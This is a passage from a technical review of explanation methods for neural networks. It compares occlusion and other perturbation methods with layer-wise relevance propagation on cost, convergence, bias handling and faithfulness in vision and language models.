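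In the three-patch example, the RISE scores of the dog and the lead are 7 and 6.5, a gap of 0.5. It takes about 200 random masks to reduce the error in that gap to 0.25, whereas running all eight possible masks once gives the exact answer. Random sampling makes sense only when there are too many masks to run them all.

The quality of the explanation depends on the share of the image that each mask hides, as well as on the number of masks. *Soft Local Completeness* presents a method that looks for patch scores whose sum over the visible patches matches the model's output for each mask. Its quality measure, the insertion score minus the deletion score, was 22.5 percentage points on a small vision transformer with 10 masks, 42.1 with 100, 53.3 with 1,000 and 54.3 with 2,000, so the gains were small after about 1,000. But when each patch was visible with probability 0.9, the method scored only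 27.3, compared with 54.0 at probability 0.3. If nine tenths of the image is visible, the output probably changes too little for each mask to be informative.

By default, the method searches for the best probability separately for each image. It tries 50 masks at each of 13 settings for each of two patch sizes, which adds 1,300 passes to the stated count of 1,000 masks. Fixing the probability in advance cuts the time per image from 6.8 seconds to 3.4. Comparing methods by their number of masks can therefore be misleading if the counts leave out passes like these.

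### Deciding when to stop

A user does not know the true gaps between patches in advance, but can test whether the ranking has settled by repeating the run with a second random seed:

1. Draw 500 masks with one seed and 500 with another, and make a map from each set.
2. Check whether both maps rank the same patches at the top and support the same conclusion.
3. If they don't, pool the 1,000 masks into one set, draw 1,000 new ones as the other, and compare again.
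4. Once the maps agree, pool all the masks and use the combined map.

This check needs no extra passes, because every mask contributes to the final map. The combined map is also more accurate than the map from either half. If the scores in the two halves correlate at 0.8 and their errors are independent, the combined map should correlate at about 0.94 with a fully converged one.

The comparison should focus on the highest-ranked cells. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compared RISE maps made from fewer passes with maps of the same 500 ImageNet photographs made from 10,000 passes. The rank correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 passes and still only 0.73 after 7,000. One likely reason is that many of the 49 grid cells have almost no effect, so their order stays close to random even after the order of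 the important cells has settled.

Agreement between the maps from two seeds shows only that the sampling error is small. If the replacement distorts the outputs, it distorts both maps in the same way.

### Passes, time and memory

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. In a 2026 benchmark, occlusion took 11.0 seconds and an LRP variant took 57 milliseconds. LRP's speed advantage shrinks when explaining many classes, because it needs a new backward pass for each class. Every forward pass returns the logits of all classes, so the 197 forward passes that occlusion uses to explain "pomeranian" also explain the other 999 ImageNet classes.

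A GPU can process many masked images together in a batch, which shortens the user's wait. With 64 images per batch, 730 passes take 12 batches. Increasing the batch size helps only until the GPU is fully occupied, but spreading the batches over ten GPUs shortens the wait further. The total computation stays about the same in either case, and someone who pays a provider for each image still pays for all 730.

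The number of passes per second varies widely. Fel and colleagues ran RISE's 8,000 masks in 13.2 seconds in batches of 64, or about 600 passes per second. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) cites a case in which 500,000 passes for one image took an hour on a GPU, or about 140 per second. According to Stefani and colleagues, hiding one pixel at a time can take several hours per image, but at 600 passes per second it would take 83 seconds. Pass counts are a fair way to compare methods on the same model, but converting them into time requires knowing the model, the hardware and the batch size.

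Batching also uses more memory, since the GPU has to hold intermediate results for every image in the batch. If memory runs out, occlusion can process one image at a time, which takes about as much memory as ordinary use of the model. LRP needs more because it has to keep each layer's activations for the backward pass, while an ordinary forward pass can discard them once later layers have used them. An LRP implementation can save memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer.

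Memory use can decide which method is usable on a large model. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, tested a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines LRP with gradients. That method used more than twice as much memory as a plain forward pass, and even with memory optimisations it could not explain a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 GB. Deiseroth and colleagues' own perturbation method, AtMan, used about as much memory as a forward pass and could explain that model. AtMan took one to three seconds to score the 144 tokens of an image, roughly ten times as long as the LRP-based method on models where both could run.

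LRP's layer-specific rules also cost developer time on a new architecture, whereas occlusion works without any changes.

### Making each pass cheaper

Two masked versions of a photograph share most of their pixels, so a convolutional network repeats most of its calculations when it processes both. Nakandala and colleagues built a tool called Krypton that avoids this repetition by storing every layer's output for the original photograph and recalculating only the parts that change for each hidden square. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one pixel beyond its centre in each direction, so hiding a 16-pixel square changes an area 18 pixels wide after one such layer and 20 pixels wide after two. The 18-pixel area is 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image. The affected share grows in deeper layers, which limits the saving.

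Krypton produced exact heatmaps up to five times faster than ordinary batched occlusion, using the same number of masked images. But the user needs access to the network's internals and enough memory for the stored layer outputs, neither of which basic occlusion requires. The approach suits transformers poorly because attention lets a change in one token affect all the others from the first layer onward.

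In a vision transformer, dropping the hidden tokens reduces the work per forward pass. If a mask hides half of the 196 image tokens, the layers that process tokens separately do about half as much work, and the number of comparisons between pairs of tokens falls to about a quarter. Basic occlusion saves almost nothing because it drops only one of the 196 tokens in each pass. Covert and colleagues block attention to hidden tokens, which removes their influence but doesn't provide this saving, because the model still processes them.

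In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) found that TIS, a method that removes subsets of tokens, took 1.2 seconds per map on ViT-B/16. It had better insertion and deletion scores than two other perturbation methods, which took 0.9 and 13.6 seconds. The methods differ in several ways, so the timings do not show how much time dropping tokens saves by itself. The main drawback of TIS is that its maps are blocky, because the smallest area it can hide is one token, or 16 × 16 pixels.

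### Running fewer passes

Coarse-to-fine search starts with large patches and then examines only the most important ones in detail. On a 224-pixel image, a grid of 32-pixel squares takes 50 passes. Dividing each of the ten highest-scoring squares into 16 smaller ones adds 160, for a total of 210, compared with 785 for using 8-pixel squares everywhere. Krypton combines this kind of search with the reuse of layer outputs and one further approximation, and ran up to 35 times faster than ordinary occlusion. The approximations make the heatmap less exact, by an amount that the user can adjust.

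A coarse-to-fine search cannot recover evidence that the coarse map misses. If one large square contains a patch that adds 4 to the output and another that subtracts 4, the square scores 0 and the search skips it. Duplicated evidence causes a similar problem. If the two pomeranians are in different squares, the search examines only the lead. If they share a square, the coarse map shows them but the fine map does not. The coarse map is therefore worth keeping alongside the fine one.

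A more drastic shortcut estimates the masked outputs without running the model on them. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses a first-order approximation,

f(masked input) ≈ f(x) + gradient · (masked input − x)

The output and gradient at x are enough to estimate the effect of any mask, so averaging over many sampled replacements takes almost no longer than using one. But the estimate requires gradients and assumes that hiding a patch changes the input only slightly. Because it turns occlusion into a gradient method, it is least accurate where the two differ most. In the earlier model 6·min(1, x), with x equal to 3, it would give an occlusion score of 0 instead of 6.

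Users can also spread the masks more evenly. Random masks tend to cluster, covering some combinations several times and missing others. Fel and colleagues use a low-discrepancy sequence, which is designed to leave fewer gaps. They score each patch with its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the patch, alone or in combination with others.

In the three-patch example, the outputs of the eight masks have a variance of 7.75. Each dog contributes 2.25 by itself, the interaction between them contributes another 2.25, and the lead contributes 1. Each dog's total index is therefore 4.5/7.75, or 0.58, and the lead's is 1/7.75, or 0.13. The dogs rank above the lead, as they do under the other methods that average over many masks.

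The method takes N(d + 2) passes, where d is the number of patches and N is a setting that controls accuracy. With an 11 × 11 grid and N = 32, that is 3,936 passes, about half of RISE's 8,000. On one version of ResNet-50 the deletion score was 0.121, slightly better than RISE's 0.127. Cutting the passes to 492 worsened the score to 0.151, still better than the 0.235 from removing pixels at random. The rankings also settled faster. Their correlation with the method's own 10,000-pass map was 0.8 after 1,000 passes and 0.97 after 7,000. However, the scoring formula and the masks also differ from RISE's, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from even spacing.

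Variance is never negative, so the Sobol index cannot show whether a patch raises or lowers the output. Fel and colleagues offer a version that multiplies each index by the sign of the patch's basic occlusion score, which takes about one more pass per patch. In the three-patch example, this would remove both dogs from the map because their occlusion scores are 0.

More passes do not always give a better explanation. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, Fel and colleagues removed the top-ranked words and measured how far the prediction of the language model BERT fell, with lower scores being better. Leaving out one word at a time scored 0.531, and the Sobol method scored 0.662. The Sobol masks removed about half the words, often including several that were critical to the prediction. When the masks removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527, about the same as the much simpler method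 of leaving out one word at a time.

AtMan reduces the attention that a transformer gives to one token, leaving the input unchanged. It multiplies the token's attention scores by 0.1 in every layer, before the model turns them into weights, and records how much less likely the original output becomes. In the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect on the model's prediction of "fries".

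This still takes one pass per token unless the user groups the tokens, which in text can mean suppressing a whole clause or sentence at once. A 500-token document split into 25 chunks would take 26 passes instead of 501, but the scores would not show which words in a chunk matter.

For images, AtMan also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to the chosen token's. This can find duplicated evidence without averaging over thousands of masks, though it does not reduce the number of passes. If the two pomeranians have similar embeddings, suppressing either one suppresses both, and the scores become roughly 6, 6 and 2. The method would miss duplicates that don't look alike, such as a dog and a sign with the word "pomeranian" on it.

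Deiseroth and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the maps matched human annotations. On photographs, AtMan's mean average precision was 65.5, compared with 58.3 for the LRP-based method and 60.5 for the best of the other gradient methods. On questions about a text, it scored 73.7, compared with 72.7 for the LRP-based method. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a model may rely on something the annotators did not mark.

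Reducing attention also differs from hiding a token. Multiplying a negative attention score by 0.1 raises it, so a token that the model gave little attention to can receive more. Deiseroth and colleagues tried subtracting from the scores instead, which worked slightly better for single tokens but slightly worse for groups of similar ones.

### Training a second network to predict the scores

Someone who needs many maps for the same model can train a second network to produce them. ViT-Shapley, proposed by Covert and colleagues, estimates the Shapley values of all 196 patches in a single forward pass. The second network predicts a score for every patch. For each random mask, the scores of the visible patches should add up to the model's output on the masked image minus its output with every patch hidden. Training minimises the squared difference over masks drawn according to the Shapley weights,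 so it never needs the true Shapley values.

Covert and colleagues prove a limit on the average error of the predicted scores,

average error ≤ √(2H · (L − L*))

Here L is the second network's loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would give, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.9, for 196 patches. In practice L* is unknown, and it isn't zero when patches interact. In the three-patch example, training would use the six masks that hide one or two patches. The exact values 3, 3 and 2 miss the output by 3 on four of these masks, so L* is 6. A high loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean the predicted scores are wrong.

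The scores may also describe a slightly different model from the original classifier. If the classifier was not trained on masked images, Covert and colleagues first fine-tune a copy to handle them, and the second network explains that copy.

Schinagl and colleagues train their network, AHA, directly on the deletion and insertion tests. Both tests sort pixels by importance, and sorting has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of it. AHA produces a map in 0.016 seconds, which is comparable to fast gradient-based methods and 50 to 850 times faster than the three perturbation methods they timed.

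Training AHA for one classifier took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA saves time overall after about 1,200 maps compared with the slowest perturbation method, and after about 19,000 compared with the fastest. These figures are for elapsed time; in GPU time they are roughly four times higher, because training used four GPUs and the timings used one. A user who wants a few hundred maps would finish sooner with a perturbation method.

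On ViT-B/16, AHA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473, slightly below TIS's 0.496. Adjusting the network to each photograph with three gradient steps raised the result to 0.527, but increased the time to 0.55 seconds and required gradients from the classifier. AHA has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the insertion and deletion tests. That advantage does not fully explain the result, since AHA also scored slightly higher than TIS, 0.555 to 0.543, on a related test it had not trained on.

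The more serious limitation is that, without the extra gradient steps, AHA never runs the classifier on the photograph being explained. It predicts a map from the photograph and the class, using what it learned about the classifier during training. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated the risk by fine-tuning a classifier on a set of photographs where every one labelled "sunglasses" contained a small white circle. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, highlighted ordinary features of the class, and its maps shifted towards the circle only as gradient steps were applied. If an update made the pomeranian classifier rely on leads, an explainer trained before the update could miss the change, whereas occlusion would test the updated classifier directly.

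## Why occlusion and relevance propagation give different scores

Occlusion and LRP give the same scores on a linear model with no constant term if hidden inputs are set to zero. The scores can differ widely on real networks, which are nonlinear and contain many constants. One reason is that the two methods measure different things. Another is that LRP scores depend on the user's choice of sharing rule and on how the network arranges its calculations, neither of which affects occlusion.

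### The ε-rule and its relatives

To keep LRP's sharing formula from dividing by a number close to zero, the ε-rule adds a small number ε to the divisor:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) ] · Rₖ, where zₖ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ

As before, aᵢwᵢₖ is the amount that neuron i sends to neuron k. The new term bₖ is the bias of neuron k, a constant it adds whatever the input. Suppose a neuron with no bias has a relevance of 1 and receives 3 and −2.9. Its total is 0.1, so without ε the shares are 30 and −29. With ε at 0.1 they are 15 and −14.5, which are less extreme but add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

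Other common rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive ones, which makes maps less noisy but biases them towards positive evidence (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, *HiLRP*, 2026). The z⁺-rule ignores negative contributions and shares the relevance among the positive ones. The αβ-rule gives α times the relevance to the positive contributions and −β times to the negative ones, with α − β = 1. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the αβ-rule conserves relevance only if every neuron receives contributions of both signs. If α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 8 and only positive contributions passes on 16.

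Users often apply different rules to different layers, and Sarpong and Commey say this gives more faithful maps than any single rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the ε-rule works well for language, while other rules suit the convolutional layers of image models better.

Sarpong and Commey also warn that some rules give relevance to inputs that have no effect. For example, let f = ReLU(a + d) − ReLU(d), where ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. For positive inputs, f equals a, whatever d is. If a and d are both 1, the two neurons output 2 and 1, and f is 1. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative contribution and gives all the relevance to the first neuron, so a and d get 0.5 each. Occlusion assigns 1 to a and 0 to d.

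### When LRP is the same as a gradient

Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule amounts to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. Each neuron's activation function converts its total z into its output. An ordinary gradient uses the slope of this function, but the ε-rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the output to z. They assume that ε is negligible and that the divisor includes the bias.

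For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the ε-rule therefore gives exactly the gradient times the input. Occlusion with a zero replacement uses the average gradient between zero and the input's value, so the two scores can differ when the gradient changes over that range.

We can build the earlier model, 6·min(1, x), as 6·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 3 its gradient is zero, so the ε-rule gives x a score of 0 and assigns all 6 points to the bias, while occlusion gives x a score of 6. LRP can therefore miss the effect of a saturated input, just as a plain gradient can.

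For other activation functions, the ratio can differ greatly from the slope. With tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 when z is 0, so the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule did not give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units because relevance was concentrated on a few inputs.

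### Who gets the bias's share?

To apply LRP to the three-patch example, we need an actual network. One that computes the right outputs is

f = 6·ReLU(a + b) − 6·ReLU(a + b − 1) + 2·ReLU(c)

With all patches visible, the three neurons output 2, 1 and 1, so their relevances are 12, −6 and 2. The first neuron passes a relevance of 6 to each dog, and the third passes 2 to the lead.

The scores now depend on the second neuron, which receives 1 from each dog and −1 from its bias. If the bias receives its share of the relevance, each dog gets −6 from this neuron and the bias gets +6, so the final scores are 0, 0 and 2. If only the inputs can receive relevance, the neuron's −6 is split equally between the dogs, and the scores are 3, 3 and 2.

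In this example, the bias-keeping version gives the same scores as occlusion, and the other version gives the Shapley values. Both versions account for all 8 points, but a heatmap normally doesn't show the bias, so the bias-keeping version's heatmap leaves out most of the output.

Published methods differ in how they handle the bias. Arras and colleagues let it absorb relevance and note that the input scores then add up to the logit only if every bias is zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check an implementation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also treats relevance given to biases as absorbed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) leaves the bias out of the propagation because it carries no information specific to the input. In the three-patch network, however, the bias of −1 strongly affects how the model uses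 the dogs, because it makes a second dog redundant.

### Different networks with the same outputs

Another network gives the same output for all eight masks:

f = 6·ReLU(a) + 6·ReLU(b − a) + 2·ReLU(c)

If a is visible, the first neuron supplies the 6 points and the second outputs zero. If only b is visible, the second neuron supplies the 6 points. With everything visible, LRP assigns all 6 points to a and none to b, so the scores are 6, 0 and 2. There is no bias, so LRP doesn't need a rule for handling it. Swapping a and b in the formula would change the scores to 0, 6 and 2.

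These scores are also unstable. If the value of b rises from 1 to 1.001, the output rises by only 0.006, but the scores become 0, 6.006 and 2. The second neuron now outputs slightly more than zero, and its relevance goes to the two dogs as large amounts of opposite sign.

LRP has this problem even when two networks give the same output for partly faded patches. The two networks above differ there, since at a = b = 0.5 the dogs add 6 in the original network and 3 in the new one. But the formula 6 − 6·ReLU(1 − a − b) + 2·ReLU(c) equals the original for all inputs that are zero or more. With everything visible, its first neuron outputs zero, and the 6 points come from a constant. If biases can't receive relevance, all 8 points go to the lead.

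| Network for the dogs' part of f | Does the bias keep its share? | LRP scores (a, b, c) | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6·ReLU(a + b) − 6·ReLU(a + b − 1) | Yes | 0, 0, 2 | −0.5 |
| 6·ReLU(a + b) − 6·ReLU(a + b − 1) | No | 3, 3, 2 | +0.5 |
| 6 − 6·ReLU(1 − a − b) | Yes | 0, 0, 2 | −0.5 |
| 6 − 6·ReLU(1 − a − b) | No | 0, 0, 8 | −0.5 |
| 6·ReLU(a) + 6·ReLU(b − a) | No bias | 6, 0, 2 | 0 |

Occlusion gives 0, 0 and 2 for every network in the table because it uses only the outputs. It still does badly in the deletion test, where its SRG is −0.5, the worst possible for these patches. The test hides the second dog while the first is still hidden, and occlusion never measured the effect of hiding both.

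### Predicting the effect of removing several features

Ancona and colleagues' proof about linear models concerns a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. Occluding one feature at a time satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. If there are N features, Sensitivity-N means that all the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for an input of zeros. The ε-rule satisfies Sensitivity-N if the network has no biases and each activation function outputs zero for an input of zero.

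Nonlinear models force a trade-off, which the three-patch example shows for occlusion and the LRP scores of 3, 3 and 2.

| Patches hidden | Fall in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of LRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a and b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| b and c | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| all | 8 | 2 | 8 |

For single patches, the correlation with the fall in output is +1 for the occlusion scores and −1 for the LRP scores. For pairs of patches, the signs are reversed.

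Real models rarely satisfy the property exactly, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to satisfying it. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models included small networks for handwritten digits, the image classifier Inception V3 and two classifiers of film reviews.

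Occlusion was best at predicting the effect of removing a single feature, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew. On simple models, the correlation stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. For large sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend methods that take more account of joint effects, namely integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) and LRP. The recommendation is weaker for LRP's ε-rule. On ReLU networks, the rule is just the gradient times the input, and in the first row of the table of networks it misses the dogs' joint effect completely.

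Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero one at a time, following the rankings given by occlusion and by integrated gradients. The output changed faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and faster with integrated gradients' ranking after that. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the digit, where no single pixel matters much but filling or clearing a whole area might.

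### Multiplication and attention

The rules so far cover neurons that add up their inputs. Transformers also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and LRP needs another rule for these products. A common choice is to give each factor half the relevance.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing relevance equally between the two factors of a product makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Its example is y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12 to divide equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6, although both networks give the same output as each other for any input. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion of one feature at a time, gives each input 24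 in either order, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero, but these scores add up to 72, three times the output.

In a transformer, attention mixes information between tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares queries with keys to get scores Z, and a softmax turns these into attention weights A that add up to one. A token's output is the average of the values V, weighted by A. Both A and V depend on the input, and researchers disagree about how to divide the relevance between them.

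CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives half to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with the rule

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · [ R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ) ]

and divides the result equally between queries and keys.

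Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and both have a value of 4. The output is 4. If its relevance is 8, CP-LRP gives 6 and 2 to the two values. AttnLRP gives 3 and 1 to the values and another 3 and 1 to the weights, whose relevance therefore totals 4. The softmax rule then passes on nothing, because 3 − 0.75 × 4 and 1 − 0.25 × 4 are both zero. This makes some sense, since moving attention between two tokens with equal values wouldn't change the output, but it loses half the original relevance.

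This loss also occurs in real models. Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP kept 0.82. Arras and colleagues argue that the loss is justifiable because the softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias.

CP-LRP has a different weakness. A token can influence the output by directing attention to another token, without supplying any useful value of its own. CP-LRP leaves that influence out of its scores, but hiding the token would reveal it.

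You et al. tested whether the order of multiplication in attention changes the AttnLRP map of a trained network. They removed the softmax, so that (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same result, and built two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same weights, one using each order. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. The leave-one-out scores came from zeroing one pixel at a time, which often has little effect, so this low agreement may be partly due to a weak reference. That can't explain the difference between the two AttnLRP maps, because they were compared directly with each other.

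Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. You et al. therefore only suggest that standard transformers have the same problem. In older image networks, developers reduce a similar dependence by merging each batch normalisation layer, which rescales activations, into the convolution before it. You et al. propose treating a whole attention block as one unit but haven't developed a rule for it.

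### Leave-one-out and LRP on BERT

You et al. also compared the methods on two versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to judge film reviews. One was trained on SST, which contains single sentences, and the other on IMDB, which contains whole reviews. For leave-one-out, they blocked attention to one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They then correlated each method's scores with these changes. They also ran a deletion test in both orders and took the difference between the results, as in SRG.

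| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Deletion test, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers, had almost no correlation with leave-one-out. On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but on whole reviews the two agreed with it almost equally well.

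You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower agreement to its softmax rule for two reasons. When the attention scores are all close to zero, the softmax still outputs equal weights, so LRP may spread relevance over tokens that contribute nothing. The rule also relies on the slope of the softmax at the current input, which poorly predicts the effect of removing a token. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also gives the values all the relevance instead of half. Either difference could explain the result.

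Switching from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's in only some layers tests which layers matter. On SST, switching only the last layer left the correlation at 0.22, switching the last three raised it to 0.38, and switching the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from switching all twelve. On IMDB, the highest correlation was only 0.30, and switching just the last two layers lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20. The SST results therefore give good support to the conclusion that the middle and later layers cause most of the disagreement, but the IMDB results give it little.

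The same experiment shows that closer agreement with leave-one-out doesn't guarantee a better score on the deletion test. On SST, the version that correlated most with leave-one-out (0.55) scored 0.77 on the deletion test, below the 0.83 of unmodified AttnLRP.

### Is leave-one-out the right reference?

You et al. treat leave-one-out scores as the true importance of each token, with good reason. Each score comes from removing a token and measuring the change in the model's output. Because the scores depend only on inputs and outputs, two networks that compute the same function give the same scores. An LRP score does not directly measure the effect of any particular change to the input.

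However, their own deletion tests are evidence against it, because leave-one-out scored less than half as much as either version of LRP on IMDB. Long reviews probably contain more duplicated evidence than single sentences, for example when a reviewer calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful". In the three-patch example, the scores 3, 3 and 2 have a correlation of −1 with leave-one-out, yet they have the best possible SRG. A low correlation can therefore mean that LRP has assigned relevance to duplicates that leave-one-out missed.

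The IMDB comparison is also somewhat unfair to occlusion. To save time, the deletion test hid blocks of 16 tokens, but leave-one-out scored single tokens. Occlusion could have hidden the same blocks. A 512-token review has 32 blocks, so this would have taken 33 forward passes instead of 513, and it would have captured duplicates within each block. You and colleagues don't report this version, so the gap between 3.14 and 6.75 doesn't show how well occlusion can do with suitable patches. Their SST test hid only single tokens, and the three methods scored almost the same. They also acknowledge that masking a token may create an unfamiliar input, which would distort both the reference and the deletion test.

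Arras and colleagues, including Wojciech Samek, who co-developed LRP, instead ask how the logit the model produced breaks down into contributions. They argue that this value is directly related to the prediction and that a decomposition can cover neurons and layers as well as tokens. They object that perturbation methods need extra passes and that users must choose the type and number of perturbations, ordinarily with no correct answer to tune against. This criticism is fair, given how much the replacement and patch size can change an occlusion map. But LRP also has settings, including the rule for each layer and the treatment of biases, and users have no correct answer for those either.

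Arras and colleagues used grammar as the reference instead of leave-one-out. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the two verbs' logits. A good explanation should highlight the verb's subject. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject contained one of the two highest-scoring tokens. "LRP" here means the version that holds attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does.

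| Model | LRP | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 24.1% |

Both versions of LRP did far better than chance, but which did better depended on the model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. On BERT, AttnLRP found the subject more often, although CP-LRP had agreed better with leave-one-out on SST. The grammatical subject is an imperfect reference, because a model might choose the right verb from other clues. The test also left out perturbation methods, so it shows that LRP finds relevant words, but not whether it finds them better than occlusion does.

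### Later work on transformers

Much of the later research tries to restore conservation. Normalisation layers often break it because they rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output the same, so the gradient times the input adds up to zero across the layer. The usual fix is to treat the scaling factor as a constant. Arras and colleagues show that, with this and similar changes, both versions of LRP for transformers can run as an ordinary gradient calculation. Their code was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier AttnLRP toolbox.

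When a layer has no suitable rule, relevance propagation can produce wrong totals without any visible sign in the heatmap. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five vision transformers that merge tokens or restrict attention as the image passes through the network. On four of them the relevance at the input added up to zero, and on the fifth it was about three times the logit. The maps still looked sensible, and on the fifth model the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 98% of the time.

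The paper's own method, HiLRP, has rules for these layers and holds attention weights constant. Its pixel scores no longer sum to zero, but they still add up to only 0.13 to 0.77 of the logit, depending on the model. HiLRP's ranking of image segments had rank correlations of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.42 with estimated Shapley values on three models, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. LRP can therefore partly recover what occlusion measures when many combinations of patches are hidden, though the figures are imprecise because they come from 50 images per model.

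The two methods' scores can also differ because of how they treat position. A transformer needs separate information about where each token is, and *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave this information no relevance. The paper adds rules for it and combines the resulting scores with AttnLRP's. In deletion tests on DeiT, a vision transformer, this improved the result by about 4 points on average when the least important patches were hidden first, but made it slightly worse in half the cases when the most important were hidden first. The final scores add up only the positive contributions, so they can't show which patches lower the output. In occlusion, painting a patch grey hides its content but leaves its position information in the model, while dropping the token removes both.

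Writing rules for every new architecture is slow. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this by attaching rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the calculation steps in 15 architectures. But for addition, the paper suggests sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size, which can give an input the wrong sign, as in the earlier example of f = 3x₁ − x₂.

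*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses AttnLRP's approach to the softmax because it is stable, even though the scores then no longer add up exactly, as conservation would require. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chooses the rules for each model by testing which combination gives the most faithful explanations. In one of its models, replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with one that holds the attention weights constant hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. The choice of attention rule therefore matters much less on some models than it did on SST.

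LRP can also predict the results of real interventions very well when the calculation includes the replacement. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used LRP to approximate activation patching, which replaces the activity of one component inside a model with its activity on a different input. Activation patching resembles occlusion but acts on the model's internals. For example, a prompt might mention Ben and Anna and then end with "Ben gave a book to". The replacement activity came from the same prompt with the names swapped.

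Rezaei Jafari and colleagues multiplied the difference between the two activities by a coefficient from LRP. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, their estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 using ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component.

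## Which explanation better predicts what the model does

When an occlusion map and an LRP map of the same photograph disagree, there is no known correct answer to check them against, because nobody knows in advance what the network relied on. Researchers instead use four kinds of test. Each measures a different property, and a worthless map could do well on any one of them.

| Test | What it measures | A worthless map that does well |
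|---|---|---|
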